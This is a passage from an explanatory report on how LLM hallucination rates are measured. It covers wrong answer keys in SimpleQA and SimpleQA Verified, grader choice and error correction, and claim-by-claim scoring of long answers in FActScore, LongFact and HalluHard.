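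The most common faults were the ones the criteria were meant to prevent. Some questions about the distance between two cities did not specify road or air distance. The sources on Nixon's retirement disagreed. A question about when John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce appeared at the Pacific National Exhibition had two right answers, 2014 and 2015.

The true error rate could be higher than 3%, because the check could find an error only where the third trainer disagreed with the key. It would have missed any error that all three trainers took from the same mistaken page. Wei and colleagues also assume that the grader never passed a wrong answer.

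*Wrong with Confidence* (2026) shows that raters can agree on a wrong label. Its raters labelled replies as correct, incorrect or abstained. Many replies only asked the user for missing information and should have been labelled abstained, but the raters labelled most of them incorrect. Both raters labelled 19 of these replies, and they agreed on the wrong label every time. After a review of 468 replies, the researchers changed 247 labels to abstained. Of those 247 replies, 238 were to questions that left out necessary details.

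### From 4,326 questions to 1,000

Haas and colleagues at Google made SimpleQA Verified by removing more than three quarters of SimpleQA's questions. The table shows how many questions were left after each step and Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score on them. Because the model attempted almost every question, its F-score nearly equals its accuracy.

| Step | Questions left | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 | 55.1 |
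| Keep one question per source page | 3,095 | 54.3 |
| Remove near-duplicates | 2,664 | 54.4 |
| Remove questions whose sources restrict AI crawlers | 1,855 | 55.0 |
| Balance topics and types of answer | 1,218 | 54.0 |
| Resolve conflicting sources for answers other than numbers | 1,117 | 56.1 |
| Resolve conflicting sources for numbers | 1,073 | 56.5 |
| Accept a range for numbers | 1,073 | 58.4 |
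| Remove questions that every leading model got right | 1,000 | 55.6 |

Most of the cuts had nothing to do with wrong answers. For example, SimpleQA had 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded, probably because one trainer had found an easy way to produce them.

To find conflicts, Haas and colleagues compared the original sources with the answers of several models that could search the web. They removed 101 questions that were clearly ambiguous or whose sources supported different answers, and corrected others. They then removed 44 questions with numerical answers whose sources did not all give a value within 5% of the answer key.

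Together, those 145 questions make up 12% of the 1,218 that remained at that stage, four times the error rate that Wei and colleagues had estimated. The share is higher partly because Haas and colleagues could remove a question when its sources conflicted, even if the designated answer was right. It is probably also higher because they had favoured difficult questions in the earlier steps, keeping ones that three leading models all got wrong. A question with a wrong designated answer looks difficult because a model that answers it correctly is marked wrong.

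Accepting a range of numbers had a surprisingly large effect. For example, the accepted answer for the number of UN Volunteers in 2019 changed from 8,282 to anything between 8,199 and 8,365, so an answer of 8,333 became correct. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on the same 1,073 questions rose from 56.5 to 58.4, a gain of about 20 right answers. Only about 200 of the questions had numerical answers, so roughly one in ten of those went from wrong to right.

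The last step more than cancelled this gain. Haas and colleagues removed 73 questions that all the leading models had answered correctly, to leave future models more room to improve, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell to 55.6. Across all the models they tested, average scores on the old and new tests were almost identical. The faults in SimpleQA had still affected scores, since removing them made the test easier, but choosing harder questions happened to offset this.

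In December 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) reported an accuracy of 72.1% on SimpleQA Verified for Gemini 3 Pro, up from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models have probably passed that score, but scores from different testers should be compared with care. Since August 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that runs the test itself, has told models that the test is a guessing game with no penalty for a wrong answer. Without that instruction, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 2%. With it, the average share of questions declined by the models Epoch AI retested fell from 15% to under 1%. The new scores measure factual recall better, but they no longer show how readily models decline to answer when they lack the answer.

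### What wrong labels do to a score

Suppose a model is right 95% of the time and 3% of a test's labels are wrong. If the wrong labels are spread evenly and the model never happens to give one of the wrong designated answers, its measured accuracy is 0.95 × 0.97, or about 92%. More generally, if a is the model's true accuracy, w is the share of wrong labels and m is the chance that the model gives the designated answer when the label is wrong, then:

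measured accuracy = a(1 − w) + mw

The table assumes that w is 3% and m is zero.

| True accuracy | Measured accuracy | True error rate | Measured error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 48.5% | 50% | 51.5% |
| 95% | 92.2% | 5% | 7.8% |
| 99% | 96.0% | 1% | 4.0% |
| 100% | 97.0% | 0% | 3.0% |

If 3% of a test's labels are wrong, they hardly matter for a model that misses half of the questions, but they account for three quarters of the apparent errors of a model that is right 99% of the time. Even if SimpleQA Verified still had that many wrong labels, Gemini 3 Pro's true accuracy would be about 74% instead of 72%, so labels are not yet the main limit on closed-book scores. They matter much more when models can search the web, because scores are then close to perfect.

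On a test with 3% wrong labels, a model can score above 97% only by matching some of the wrong labels. It might do so because it learned from the same mistaken web page the trainers used, or because the test was in its training data. Epoch AI suspects that Qwen3-Max-Instruct was trained on SimpleQA Verified's questions.

An incomplete answer key has a similar effect to a wrong one. Zhang, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *A²Search*, looked for missing answers in 49,938 questions from three older datasets. Five models with a search tool answered each question 16 times. When a model sometimes gave the designated answer and sometimes a different one, four other models voted on whether the evidence supported the alternative. The researchers found at least one valid alternative for 19.0% of all the questions and for 27.6% of those from MuSiQue, whose questions require several steps of reasoning.

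Language models made these judgements, so the figures are estimates, but they are far above SimpleQA's 3%. A model that knew every answer to a test like MuSiQue would score only 86% if each question with alternatives had two valid answers and the model picked one at random. A tester who counted every miss as a hallucination would then report a rate of 14%, even though the model had said nothing false.

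### Questions chosen because models fail them

SimpleQA's difficulty rule keeps the test useful as models improve, but The Decoder, a technology news site, pointed out that the rule also raises the error rate.

*Chinese SimpleQA* provides enough data to estimate the size of this effect. It started with 10,000 machine-written questions and discarded about 3,690 that four models, including GPT-4o, all answered correctly. Further checks reduced the remaining 6,310 to 3,000, on which GPT-4o scored 59.3%. If GPT-4o would have scored the same on all 6,310, it would have answered about 74% of the original 10,000 correctly, and the difficulty filter alone would have raised its miss rate from about 26% to 41%. This estimate is rough because the later checks removed faulty questions and may have changed the score. The original 10,000 were also not a sample of the questions people ask.

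The way questions are selected can also put particular models at a disadvantage. Haas and colleagues used GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to decide which questions were hard. GPT-4o then scored 3.5 points lower on SimpleQA Verified than on SimpleQA, while o4-mini, which wasn't used in the selection, scored 2.9 points higher. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 each lost about 4 points, perhaps because they tend to fail on the same questions as the older Claude model. But the scores of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash barely changed, so the disadvantage doesn't always extend to a model's successors.

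Choosing questions that models fail also raises the share of questions with wrong reference answers. Suppose a tester has 10,000 questions, 100 of which have a wrong reference answer, and a model that answers 90% of questions correctly. The model will fail about 990 of the 9,900 sound questions and appear to fail nearly all of the 100 faulty ones. If the tester keeps only the failures, the share of faulty questions rises from 1% to about 9%. A tester who selects for difficulty therefore needs to check the reference answers after selecting the questions, as Wei and colleagues did, and not only before.

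The recall test in *The FACTS Leaderboard* starts with questions that many people care about, but keeps only the ones that several open models found hard. As a result, the error rate will be higher than users would see, even if the topics resemble what they ask about.

### What clear questions leave out

People usually don't check whether a question has a single answer before asking a chatbot. SimpleQA's criteria would exclude many of the Google searches in *AmbigQA*, along with any question about who currently holds an office. Leaving out such questions may cause a test to underestimate the errors users encounter, while selecting difficult facts raises the error rate. There is no reason to expect the two effects to cancel out.

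Some searches are incomplete questions, such as "what is the", an example from Lee and colleagues. Such defects seem uncommon in their data, although they describe them as prevalent. They flagged 124,000 of 10.4 million search queries as possible cases, and confirmed about 24% of those they reviewed. If the reviewed cases were typical, about 0.3% of all the queries were confirmed defects, though their method may have missed many others. Well-formed questions with more than one meaning are probably a bigger problem for chatbots.

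Models seldom point out such ambiguity. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested ten models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 1,000 *AmbigQA* questions. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models identified 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When given only the questions, the models typically answered more than 95% of them, and none asked for clarification on more than about 5%. These figures may overstate the gap between recognizing ambiguity and pointing it out, because the models also called many clear questions ambiguous. Today's leading models are newer and may behave differently.

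A direct answer to an ambiguous question is sometimes appropriate. Most people who ask when the first Harry Potter film came out want the date it reached cinemas, and would be annoyed if asked to clarify. "It reached British and American cinemas on 16 November 2001" answers the likely question and shows the user how the model interpreted it. Asking for clarification is more useful when the possible answers are far apart, as with the capital of Georgia. SimpleQA cannot measure how well a model chooses between answering and asking, because its graders would class a request for clarification as not attempted. That is reasonable for a clear question, but it gives no credit for asking about an unclear one.

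False premises can lower accuracy even more. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) reports that four leading models correctly answered 88% to 96% of well-formed questions about recent news. The researchers then made a detail in each question false, such as the person involved or the order of events. One model answered about four out of five of the altered questions incorrectly, and its daily accuracy stayed between 12% and 28%. People often misremember names and dates, so a model's score on carefully checked questions may be a poor guide to how it handles theirs.

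### Accepting more than one answer

A tester can keep an ambiguous question by listing all its valid answers. The simplest rule is to accept any of them. Min and colleagues set a harder task, in which the model has to find every answer and rewrite the question to fit each one. *DEEPAMBIGQA* (2025) and *A²Search* also score sets of answers, using precision (the share of the model's answers that are valid) and recall (the share of the valid answers that the model gives). *A²Search* combines the two in an F-score, as Min and colleagues do.

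The table applies these measures to the Harry Potter question, which has two valid dates.

| Response | Precision | Recall | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 November | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 4 November and 16 November | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 November, 16 November and 23 November | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

The response with an invented date scores higher than the response that gives one true date and nothing false. That ranking is wrong for measuring hallucination, though it may suit a researcher who wants complete lists. Precision is a better measure of hallucination because 1 minus precision is the share of the model's answers that are wrong. Precision still depends on a complete answer key, since a valid date the tester missed would count as an invention.

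## Do graders recognise a correct answer?

A sound question and a complete answer key still leave one step at which a score can go wrong. The designated answer to the IEEE award question is "Michio Sugeno", but a model may reply with a surname, a sentence or a paragraph about fuzzy sets, and a grader has to decide whether the reply matches. People do this well but slowly, so most tests use software of one of these kinds:

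- **String matching** looks for the designated answer letter for letter. A strict rule requires the whole response to match, while a looser one only requires the response to contain the designated answer.
- **Word overlap** measures how many words the two texts share. The usual measure, ROUGE-L, finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order. It divides the length of that sequence by the number of words in the designated answer, and again by the number in the response, and takes the harmonic mean of the two fractions. The tester then picks a cut-off.
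- **Entailment models** are language models trained to judge whether one text follows from another. Used strictly, they pass a response only if it follows from the designated answer.
- **Language-model judges** follow written instructions, so their criterion is whatever the instructions describe.

The table shows the verdict each grader should give on five responses if it works as intended. The judge in the last column is told to fault only false claims.

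| Response | Must contain "Michio Sugeno" | ROUGE-L of at least 0.5 | Strict entailment | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sugeno" | Wrong | Right (0.67) | Right | Right |
| "Michio Sugeno, for his work on fuzzy sets" | Right | Wrong (0.40) | Wrong | Right |
| "Michio Sugeno, for his work on jet engines" | Right | Wrong (0.40) | Wrong | Wrong |
| "Michio Kaku" (a physicist) | Wrong | Right (0.50) | Wrong | Wrong |
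| "It was not Michio Sugeno" | Right | Right (0.57) | Wrong | Wrong |

ROUGE-L accepts an answer that names the wrong man and rejects a correct answer because it is long. It also gives the same score to the answer with a true addition and the answer with a false one. The judge grades all five answers correctly, but only if it has information about what Sugeno worked on.

The looser string-matching rule can still do well on real responses. *On Early Detection of Hallucinations in Factual Question Answering* reports a 2023 check in which the rule agreed with people on 98 of 100 TriviaQA answers from the open model Falcon-40B. One of the two errors was on a question about what Hercules had to take from the Amazon queen Hippolyte. The rule rejected "the girdle of Hippolyte" because the reference answer was "Magical Girdle" and the response lacked the word "magical". In the other, the model only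 repeated the question, "Which British Prime Minister was the 1st Earl of Stockton?" The rule accepted this because the list of correct answers included both "Harold Macmillan" and "Earl of Stockton".

With only 100 responses, the true rate of agreement could be between about 93% and 99%. TriviaQA also suits the rule because its references are short and it often lists several for one question. A response is much less likely to contain a full-sentence reference, such as "The Taliban was behind the murder attempt on Malala Yousafzai" from the misconceptions test TruthfulQA.

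### Where the two criteria part

A language-model judge needs a definition of an error, and the two in common use are faithfulness and factual correctness. Valjakka and colleagues state both as formulas. Write R for the reference answers and c for a single claim in the response. R ⊨ c means that the reference gives enough evidence for the claim, R ⊭ c that it does not, and R ⊨ ¬c that it contradicts the claim. Then a response is a hallucination:

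- under faithfulness, if it contains any claim c for which R ⊭ c
- under factual correctness, if it contains any claim c for which R ⊨ ¬c, or any specific, checkable claim that is false

Suppose the question asks for the capital of France and the reference is "Paris". The response "Paris" passes on both faithfulness and factual correctness, and "Lyon" and "Paris, founded in 1887" fail on both. "Paris, which lies on the Seine" is factually correct but fails on faithfulness, because the reference does not mention the river.

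Faithfulness suits summaries, but it makes little sense for factual recall, because other claims about Paris can be true even when the answer key contains only "Paris".

### One set of answers, rates from 13% to 99%

Valjakka and colleagues measured how much the choice matters using their 900 hand-labelled answers. Three small open models (Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B) had each answered the same 300 questions, drawn in roughly equal numbers from TriviaQA, HotpotQA and TruthfulQA. The annotator checked whether each answer was factually correct, starting from the reference and searching the web where it did not settle a claim. By these labels, 44.7% of Llama's answers, 38.0% of Gemma's and 51.0% of Mistral's were hallucinations.

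Seven language-model judges then labelled the same answers: OpenAI's GPT-5.4, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, and the small open models Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each judge was given several sets of instructions. The faithfulness version defined a hallucination as any claim that the reference contradicted or did not support, and barred outside knowledge. Under the factual-correctness version, a claim did not contradict the reference merely by being absent from it, and true extra details were not hallucinations.

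The results differed most on Mistral's 300 answers. The human annotator labelled 153 of them hallucinations and 147 sound. The reported rate in the table is the share of all 300 that each grader labelled hallucinations.

| Grader | Sound answers labelled hallucinations (of 147) | Hallucinations missed (of 153) | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotator | – | – | 51.0% |
| GPT-5.4, faithfulness | 144 | 0 | 99.0% |
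| GPT-5.4, factual correctness | 40 | 17 | 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, faithfulness | 28 | 18 | 54.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, factual correctness | 24 | 20 | 52.3% |
| Llama-3-8B, factual correctness | 2 | 117 | 12.7% |
| Strict entailment | 138 | 2 | 96.3% |
| ROUGE-L, tuned cut-off | 12 | 81 | 28.0% |
| BERTScore, tuned cut-off | 40 | 51 | 47.3% |

Under the faithfulness instructions, GPT-5.4 passed only three of Mistral-7B's 300 answers, which gives a hallucination rate of 99%. With a different definition of hallucination, the same judge gave a rate of 59% for the same answers.

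GPT-5.4 was told to reject every claim the reference did not support, and a reference of a few words supports very little. Its 144 "errors" are errors only by the standard of factual correctness, so they do not show that it is a poor judge. Nobody labelled the answers by hand for faithfulness. Claude Opus 4.7 received the same instructions but behaved much as if it had been asked to judge factual correctness. This brought it close to the human labels, but it might have been the worse judge for a tester who wanted to measure faithfulness. Valjakka and colleagues did not establish why the two models differ.

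A grader's overall rate can also be nearly right even when many of its individual grades are wrong. BERTScore, which compares words by meaning instead of spelling, gave a rate of 47.3%, less than four points from the human figure. But it was wrong about 91 of the 300 answers, and its rate was close only because 40 errors in one direction offset most of the 51 in the other. GPT-5.4 with the factual-correctness instructions gave a rate further from the human figure but made only 57 errors.

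Across all 900 answers, strict entailment labelled 468 of the 499 sound ones as hallucinations and missed only six actual hallucinations. This is probably partly because it compared the response with the reference alone, without the question, and a bare name implies almost nothing. Lowering the cut-off helped only modestly.

After Valjakka and colleagues tuned ROUGE-L, it had the opposite fault. Its best cut-offs were between 0.03 and 0.07, because a 50-word answer that contains the exact two-word reference scores only about 0.08. Several published evaluations of hallucination detectors used cut-offs of 0.3 or 0.5, which would mark nearly any answer of that length as wrong.

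### What changed the verdicts

The factual-correctness instructions were also longer than the faithfulness ones and took the judge through a series of questions. To test whether this explained the improvement, Valjakka and colleagues wrote a short and a structured version for each criterion and ran all four with GPT-5-mini on the 900 answers.

| Instructions | Sound answers labelled hallucinations (of 499) | Hallucinations missed (of 401) |
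|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, short | 266 | 13 |
| Faithfulness, structured | 317 | 15 |
| Factual correctness, short | 60 | 67 |
| Factual correctness, structured | 56 | 60 |

The change in definition accounted for nearly all of the improvement. The short factual-correctness version adds only that information missing from the reference is not a hallucination if it is true. However, GPT-5-mini missed about five times as many hallucinations once it no longer rejected every unsupported claim.

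Another experiment tested directly whether true additions caused the false alarms. Valjakka and colleagues took the 140 answers that two human annotators had both labelled sound, and had GPT-5.6 Sol delete everything except the core answer. One response named Melbourne as the city on the River Yarra and added that it is the capital of Victoria, and the model deleted the part about Victoria. Human checkers rejected two faulty cuts, which left 138 pairs of original and shortened answers.

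Under the faithfulness instructions, GPT-5-mini labelled 73 of the full answers as hallucinations (52.9%) but only 32 of the shortened ones (23.2%). Its verdict changed from rejected to accepted on 45 answers and from accepted to rejected on four. Additions therefore account for more than half of the false alarms. They may also account for some of the rest, because the checkers confirmed that the core answer remained but did not confirm that every addition had been removed.

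Even with a good definition, a weak judge can miss hallucinations. All seven judges applied the factual-correctness rule properly to six simple test cases, yet one of them, Llama-3-8B, missed 117 of Mistral's 153 hallucinations. This is probably because a judge can detect a false detail only if it has stored the relevant fact, and an 8-billion-parameter model has stored few of the facts involved.

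These figures may not hold for other questions or models. The questions were all in English with short references, and the models that answered them are small and dated. More capable models might add fewer false details, or more true ones, and either would change the gap between the criteria. The benchmark also relies on one main annotator. A second person labelled 300 of the answers and disagreed with the main annotator on 29 (9.7%), and the researchers kept the main annotator's labels without settling the disagreements. Claude Opus 4.7, the best judge under the factual-correctness instructions, disagreed with the main annotator on 12.4% of all 900 answers. Some of the judges' apparent errors are therefore probably the annotator's mistakes.

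Longer answers were harder to grade. The three best judges disagreed with the annotator on 4% to 5% of answers of up to 32 tokens, but on 18% to 19% of complete answers of 96 tokens or more. A length limit cut off another 258 answers, and the judges disagreed with the annotator on 20% to 23% of those.

### The responses that confused SimpleQA's grader

SimpleQA uses short questions partly to avoid such problems. Wei and colleagues read 100 responses from each of the three verdicts and disagreed with their language-model grader on two of the 300. When they checked the answer key, the grader wrongly rejected 15 of the human trainer's answers. These were 1.6% of the trainer's right answers but more than a quarter of all the answers the grader rejected. Even a very good grader's mistakes can therefore account for much of the apparent error when nearly all the answers are right.

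Haas and colleagues looked for the grader's weak points when they built SimpleQA Verified. They had it grade each response ten times at a high temperature, then read the responses on which its verdicts varied most. Four patterns recurred:

- **A right answer with something extra.** Asked who governed Assam from February to May 1949, a model correctly named Sri Prakasa but added that he served until May 1950.
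- **A number that is nearly right.** The astronomer Annie Jump Cannon could classify 200 stars an hour by 1913, according to the key. A model answered three a minute, or 180 an hour.
- **A claim that the information is missing.** A model reported that it could find no Colombian footballer called Juan Guzmán born in 1988, and suggested that the name might be slightly different.
- **A soft refusal.** Asked how many years a character in the television series *Severance* had worked in his department, a model replied that the show never gives the exact number. The designated answer is seven.

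They then rewrote the grader's instructions, which had required a number to be correct to the last significant figure of the designated answer. The new grader receives an accepted range with each numerical answer. Counts of up to 50 usually have to match exactly, medium-sized quantities can be off by about 1%, and those above 10,000 by about 5%. The ranges make grading more consistent, but they can be odd. One question asks for the "exact number" of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018 and accepts anything from 2,006,000 to 2,217,157. An answer of 180 stars an hour for Cannon would presumably still fail, because it is 10% too low.

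Under the new instructions, a hedged answer can mention several candidates if it settles on one, and the grader judges that one. If it never settles, as in "either Malia and Sasha, or Malia and Jackie", the grader marks it as not attempted, so a model gains nothing by listing guesses. The instructions also include more examples of refusals, such as "I cannot find any information", so that the grader recognises them as abstentions.

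The remaining change is that the grader judges only the direct answer and ignores everything else in the response unless it contradicts the designated answer. This rule marks the model's answer in the Assam case correct. Like factual correctness, it does not penalise true additions, but it does not penalise false ones either. "Michio Sugeno, for his work on jet engines" is correct under SimpleQA Verified's rules but a hallucination under both of Valjakka and colleagues' formulas. The rule suits a test of whether a model can recall one fact, but the error rate leaves out any false statements the model makes around a right answer.

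### Correcting a rate for the grader's errors

A tester who knows how often a grader errs in each direction can work back from the reported rate to the true one. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. Write h for the true hallucination rate, f for the share of sound answers that the grader labels hallucinations, and m for the share of hallucinations it misses. The grader's reported rate combines the hallucinations it catches with its false alarms:

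reported rate = h(1 − m) + (1 − h)f

Solving for h gives:

h = (reported rate − f) / (1 − f − m)

To estimate f and m, people label a sample of responses that the grader has also labelled. For GPT-5.4 with the factual-correctness instructions on Mistral's answers, f is 40/147, or 27.2%, and m is 17/153, or 11.1%. The corrected rate is (0.587 − 0.272) / (1 − 0.272 − 0.111), or 51%. This necessarily matches the human figure because the error rates come from the same 300 answers. In practice, people would label a few hundred responses and the grader would label thousands more.

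The direction of the bias depends on how accurate the model is. Lee and colleagues give the example of a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. This judge overstates a model's accuracy if the model is right less than 75% of the time and understates it if the model is right more often. Uncorrected scores therefore make the gap between weak and strong models look smaller than it is.

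The correction becomes unreliable when the grader is weak. Its denominator, 1 − f − m, is a standard measure of test quality called Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information. For GPT-5.4 it is 0.62 with the factual-correctness instructions but only 0.02 with the faithfulness ones. Dividing by such a small number magnifies any error in the sample. With the faithfulness instructions, people counted 144 false alarms among the 147 sound answers, which gives a corrected rate of 51%. A count of 143 would have given 63%, and 145 would have given 27%. With the factual-correctness instructions, one extra false alarm moves the estimate by only about half a percentage point.

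Even with a fairly good grader, correcting the measured hallucination rate for grading errors may give a less precise estimate than using human labels alone. Suppose people label 200 answers, half of them hallucinations, to estimate GPT-5.4's error rates as a grader under the better instructions. By Lee and colleagues' variance formula, the corrected hallucination rate has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, however many more answers GPT-5.4 grades. If people instead labelled 200 random answers and the tester reported the share that were hallucinations, the margin would be about 7 points.

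Under their condition, a grader that is equally accurate on right and wrong answers is the better option only if it is right more than about 85% of the time. None of the seven graders they tested met the condition on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between two chatbots' replies. GPT-4.1-mini met it on another benchmark, AlpacaEval, so whether a grader is the better option depends on the task as well as the grader.

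The formula also assumes that the grader errs as often on the new responses as it did on the labelled sample. The share of right answers can differ between the two, which Lee and colleagues count as an advantage over other methods, but f and m must stay the same, and they often change when the responses come from another model. With the same instructions, GPT-5.4 wrongly rejected 12% of Llama-3-8B's correct answers and 27% of Mistral-7B's. Correcting Mistral's rate with the error rates from Llama's answers gives 59.6%, slightly further from the true 51.0% than the uncorrected 58.7%.

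Borrowed error rates can even reverse a comparison between models. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) examined two models' answers to biology questions from the exam benchmark MMLU-Pro. One judge, Mistral Large, had a J of 0.38 on Qwen 2.5 7B's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma 3 12B's. Correcting the comparison with the same error rates for both models put the wrong model ahead, with a confidence interval that excluded the true value.

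Fiedler recommends estimating J separately for each model and publishing it with the scores. If the values differ clearly, each model needs its own labelled sample. PPI++ uses such samples more safely because it avoids dividing by J. It takes the rate from the human labels and adjusts it using the difference between the grader's rate on the full test and its rate on the sample. In Fiedler's simulations, PPI++ stayed reliable at levels of J where the older formula with shared error rates did not.

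Both methods estimate the rate that the human labellers would have reported, so the labellers have to apply the definition of hallucination that the test is meant to use. If they mark true additions as hallucinations, the corrected rate will include them.

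## Can long and partly verifiable answers be scored?

Unlike a question about a birthday, which has one right answer, "Write a short biography of Michio Sugeno" has countless good ones. One biography might focus on Sugeno's education and another on the 2010 award, and both could be accurate without sharing a sentence. Nobody can write an answer key for such a request, and comparing a response with one sample biography would mostly show whether the two covered the same topics.

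Researchers score a long response by splitting it into separate statements, looking for evidence on each and combining the verdicts. This works well for names and dates, less well for vague statements, and hardly at all for things the response should have mentioned but didn't.

### How claim-by-claim scoring works

*FActScore* (2023) applied this method to biographies. A tester who follows it takes four steps:

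1. Split the response into short statements that each contain one piece of information, known as atomic facts or claims. "Michio Sugeno received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 for work on fuzzy sets" contains three: that Sugeno received the award, the year, and the reason.
2. Look for evidence on each claim in a chosen source, such as Wikipedia.
3. Mark each claim as supported or not. Some testers divide the unsupported claims into false ones and ones that nobody can check.
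4. Combine the verdicts into a score.

For a response y and a source C, the score is:

f(y) = claims in y that C supports / all claims in y

A model's FActScore is the average of f(y) over the requests it answers. The score depends on C, much as a verdict depends on the reference world, so a true claim missing from C counts against the model.

The error rate depends on how the tester splits the text. If the model gives the year of Sugeno's award as 2009, one of the three claims is false, an error rate of 33%. A tester who scored whole sentences would record 100%. One mistake can also produce many false claims. A biography that confused Sugeno with John J. Hopfield would probably also get the birthplace, career and other prizes wrong.

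The overall score also depends on how responses are averaged. Suppose one response has five claims, all supported, and another has 45 claims, of which 36 are supported. The average of the two scores (100% and 80%) is 90%, but only 41 of the 50 claims, or 82%, are supported. FActScore averages the scores of individual responses, which gives a short response as much weight as a long one.

In 2024, a test called LongFact extended the approach to many other subjects. Its automatic grader, SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), searches Google for evidence instead of relying on a fixed source. According to *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), a language model rewrites each claim so that it makes sense on its own, then writes a search query and reads the results. The model repeats the search with new queries, and after five rounds it decides whether the results support the claim.

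### One response, several rates

Suppose a biography contains 20 claims, of which 16 are supported, two are false and two cannot be checked. The table shows five ways to summarise these counts.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Does the response contain a false claim? | 2 is more than 0 | Yes |
| Supported share | 16 / 20 | 80% |
| Unsupported share | 4 / 20 | 20% |
| False share of all claims | 2 / 20 | 10% |
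| False share of checkable claims | 2 / 18 | 11% |

A tester could call any of the last three a hallucination rate. The 20% figure includes every unsupported claim, as a faithfulness grader's count would, while the 10% and 11% figures include only the claims known to be false. The uncheckable claims might be true or false, so the real share of false claims is between 10% and 20%. Readers can work out all of these figures if the tester publishes the three counts (16, 2 and 2).

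The yes-or-no measure depends heavily on the length of the response. If each claim has a 98% chance of being right, independently of the others, only 67% of responses with 20 claims will be free of errors (0.98²⁰). With 100 claims, only 13% will be. For 98% of its 20-claim responses to be free of errors, the model would have to be right about 99.9% of the time on each claim.

Errors are not independent, because a model that confuses two people will get several details wrong at once. If 2% of claims are false, a 20-claim response contains 0.4 false claims on average. The share of responses with an error could then be as high as 40%, if no response had more than one, or as low as 2%, if every faulty response were wrong throughout. So at 98% accuracy per claim, anywhere from 60% to 98% of responses could be entirely correct, and a tester has to measure that share directly.

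Both kinds of figure are useful, because someone who plans to publish a biography unchecked needs to know how often the whole text is right, while someone who will check it needs to know how many corrections to expect.

### Adjusting for saying too little

A model can get a high FActScore by writing very little. A response with four claims, all supported, scores 100%. The 20-claim example scores only 80%, although it contains four times as much supported information. The average also leaves out requests the model declines, so a model could raise its score by refusing to write about obscure people. *FActScore* acknowledges both problems and describes the score as a measure of precision, not recall.

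LongFact's score, F1@K, adds a measure of recall. The tester chooses a number K of supported claims that a full answer should contain. If S is the number of supported claims and N the number of unsupported ones, then:

- precision P = S / (S + N)
- recall R = S / K, or 1 if S is greater than K
- F1@K = 2PR / (P + R), or 0 if S is 0

The table gives the scores of three responses when K is 64, with uncheckable claims counted as unsupported.

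| Response | Supported | Unsupported | Precision | Recall | F1@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very short | 4 | 0 | 100% | 6% | 0.12 |
| The 20-claim example | 16 | 4 | 80% | 25% | 0.38 |
| Long | 64 | 16 | 80% | 100% | 0.89 |

The adjustment ranks the very short response last, as intended. But the long response scores more than twice as high as the 20-claim example, even though it contains four times as many unsupported claims.

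Like SimpleQA's F-score, F1@K encourages guessing, because adding a claim raises the expected score whenever its chance of being supported is greater than half the current score. For the 20-claim example, that threshold is only 19%. A model could therefore improve its score by adding details that are probably wrong, until it has K supported claims. Choosing K means deciding how long a good answer should be, and a length that suits a biography would be far too long for a question about a drug dose.

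A fixed penalty for false claims would discourage such guesses, as it does in short tests. Reporting precision alongside the average number of supported claims avoids choosing K or a penalty, and lets readers see whether a model improved its precision by writing less.

### HalluHard and the checking of sources

LongFact may no longer be hard enough to separate the best models. Fan and colleagues note that hallucination rates on it can fall to about 1% for OpenAI's GPT-5 models, even without search, probably because its topics are well documented on the web. They also found that SAFE, which checks claims only against the snippets a search engine returns, may reject a true claim because the evidence is in a table or footnote, or accept a false one because a snippet is ambiguous.

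The HalluHard test has 950 opening questions: 250 each on law, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. One legal question is whether a witness can testify that, the night before an alleged assault, the defendant spoke of going to visit his mother a thousand miles away. Half of the research questions come from papers with more than 1,000 citations and half from papers with 5 to 30. After the model answers, another language model generates a follow-up question based on the conversation, then a second one. Every question comes with an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

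Except in programming, the grader extracts claims that come with a reference and searches for evidence on each. Unlike SAFE, it can open web pages and PDFs and read them, and it decides for itself when it has enough evidence. A claim has to pass two checks:

- the reference exists and its details are right
- the reference supports the claim

One response, for example, cited the SimpleQA paper correctly but described its questions as covering "time-sensitive knowledge". SimpleQA's answers are not supposed to change over time, so the claim failed the second check.

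Fan and colleagues compared their grader with two postgraduate students on just over 120 claims from ten responses about research papers. The grader agreed with the students' consensus on 87.9% of the verdicts about content, compared with 81.8% for SAFE, a difference of only about seven claims. Each student needed roughly ten hours, which helps explain why testers rely on software for this work.

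The table shows hallucination rates for the two models that Fan and colleagues tested both with and without search.

| Model | Law | Research | Medicine | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning, no search | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning, search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, no search | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
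| Claude Opus 4.5, search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |

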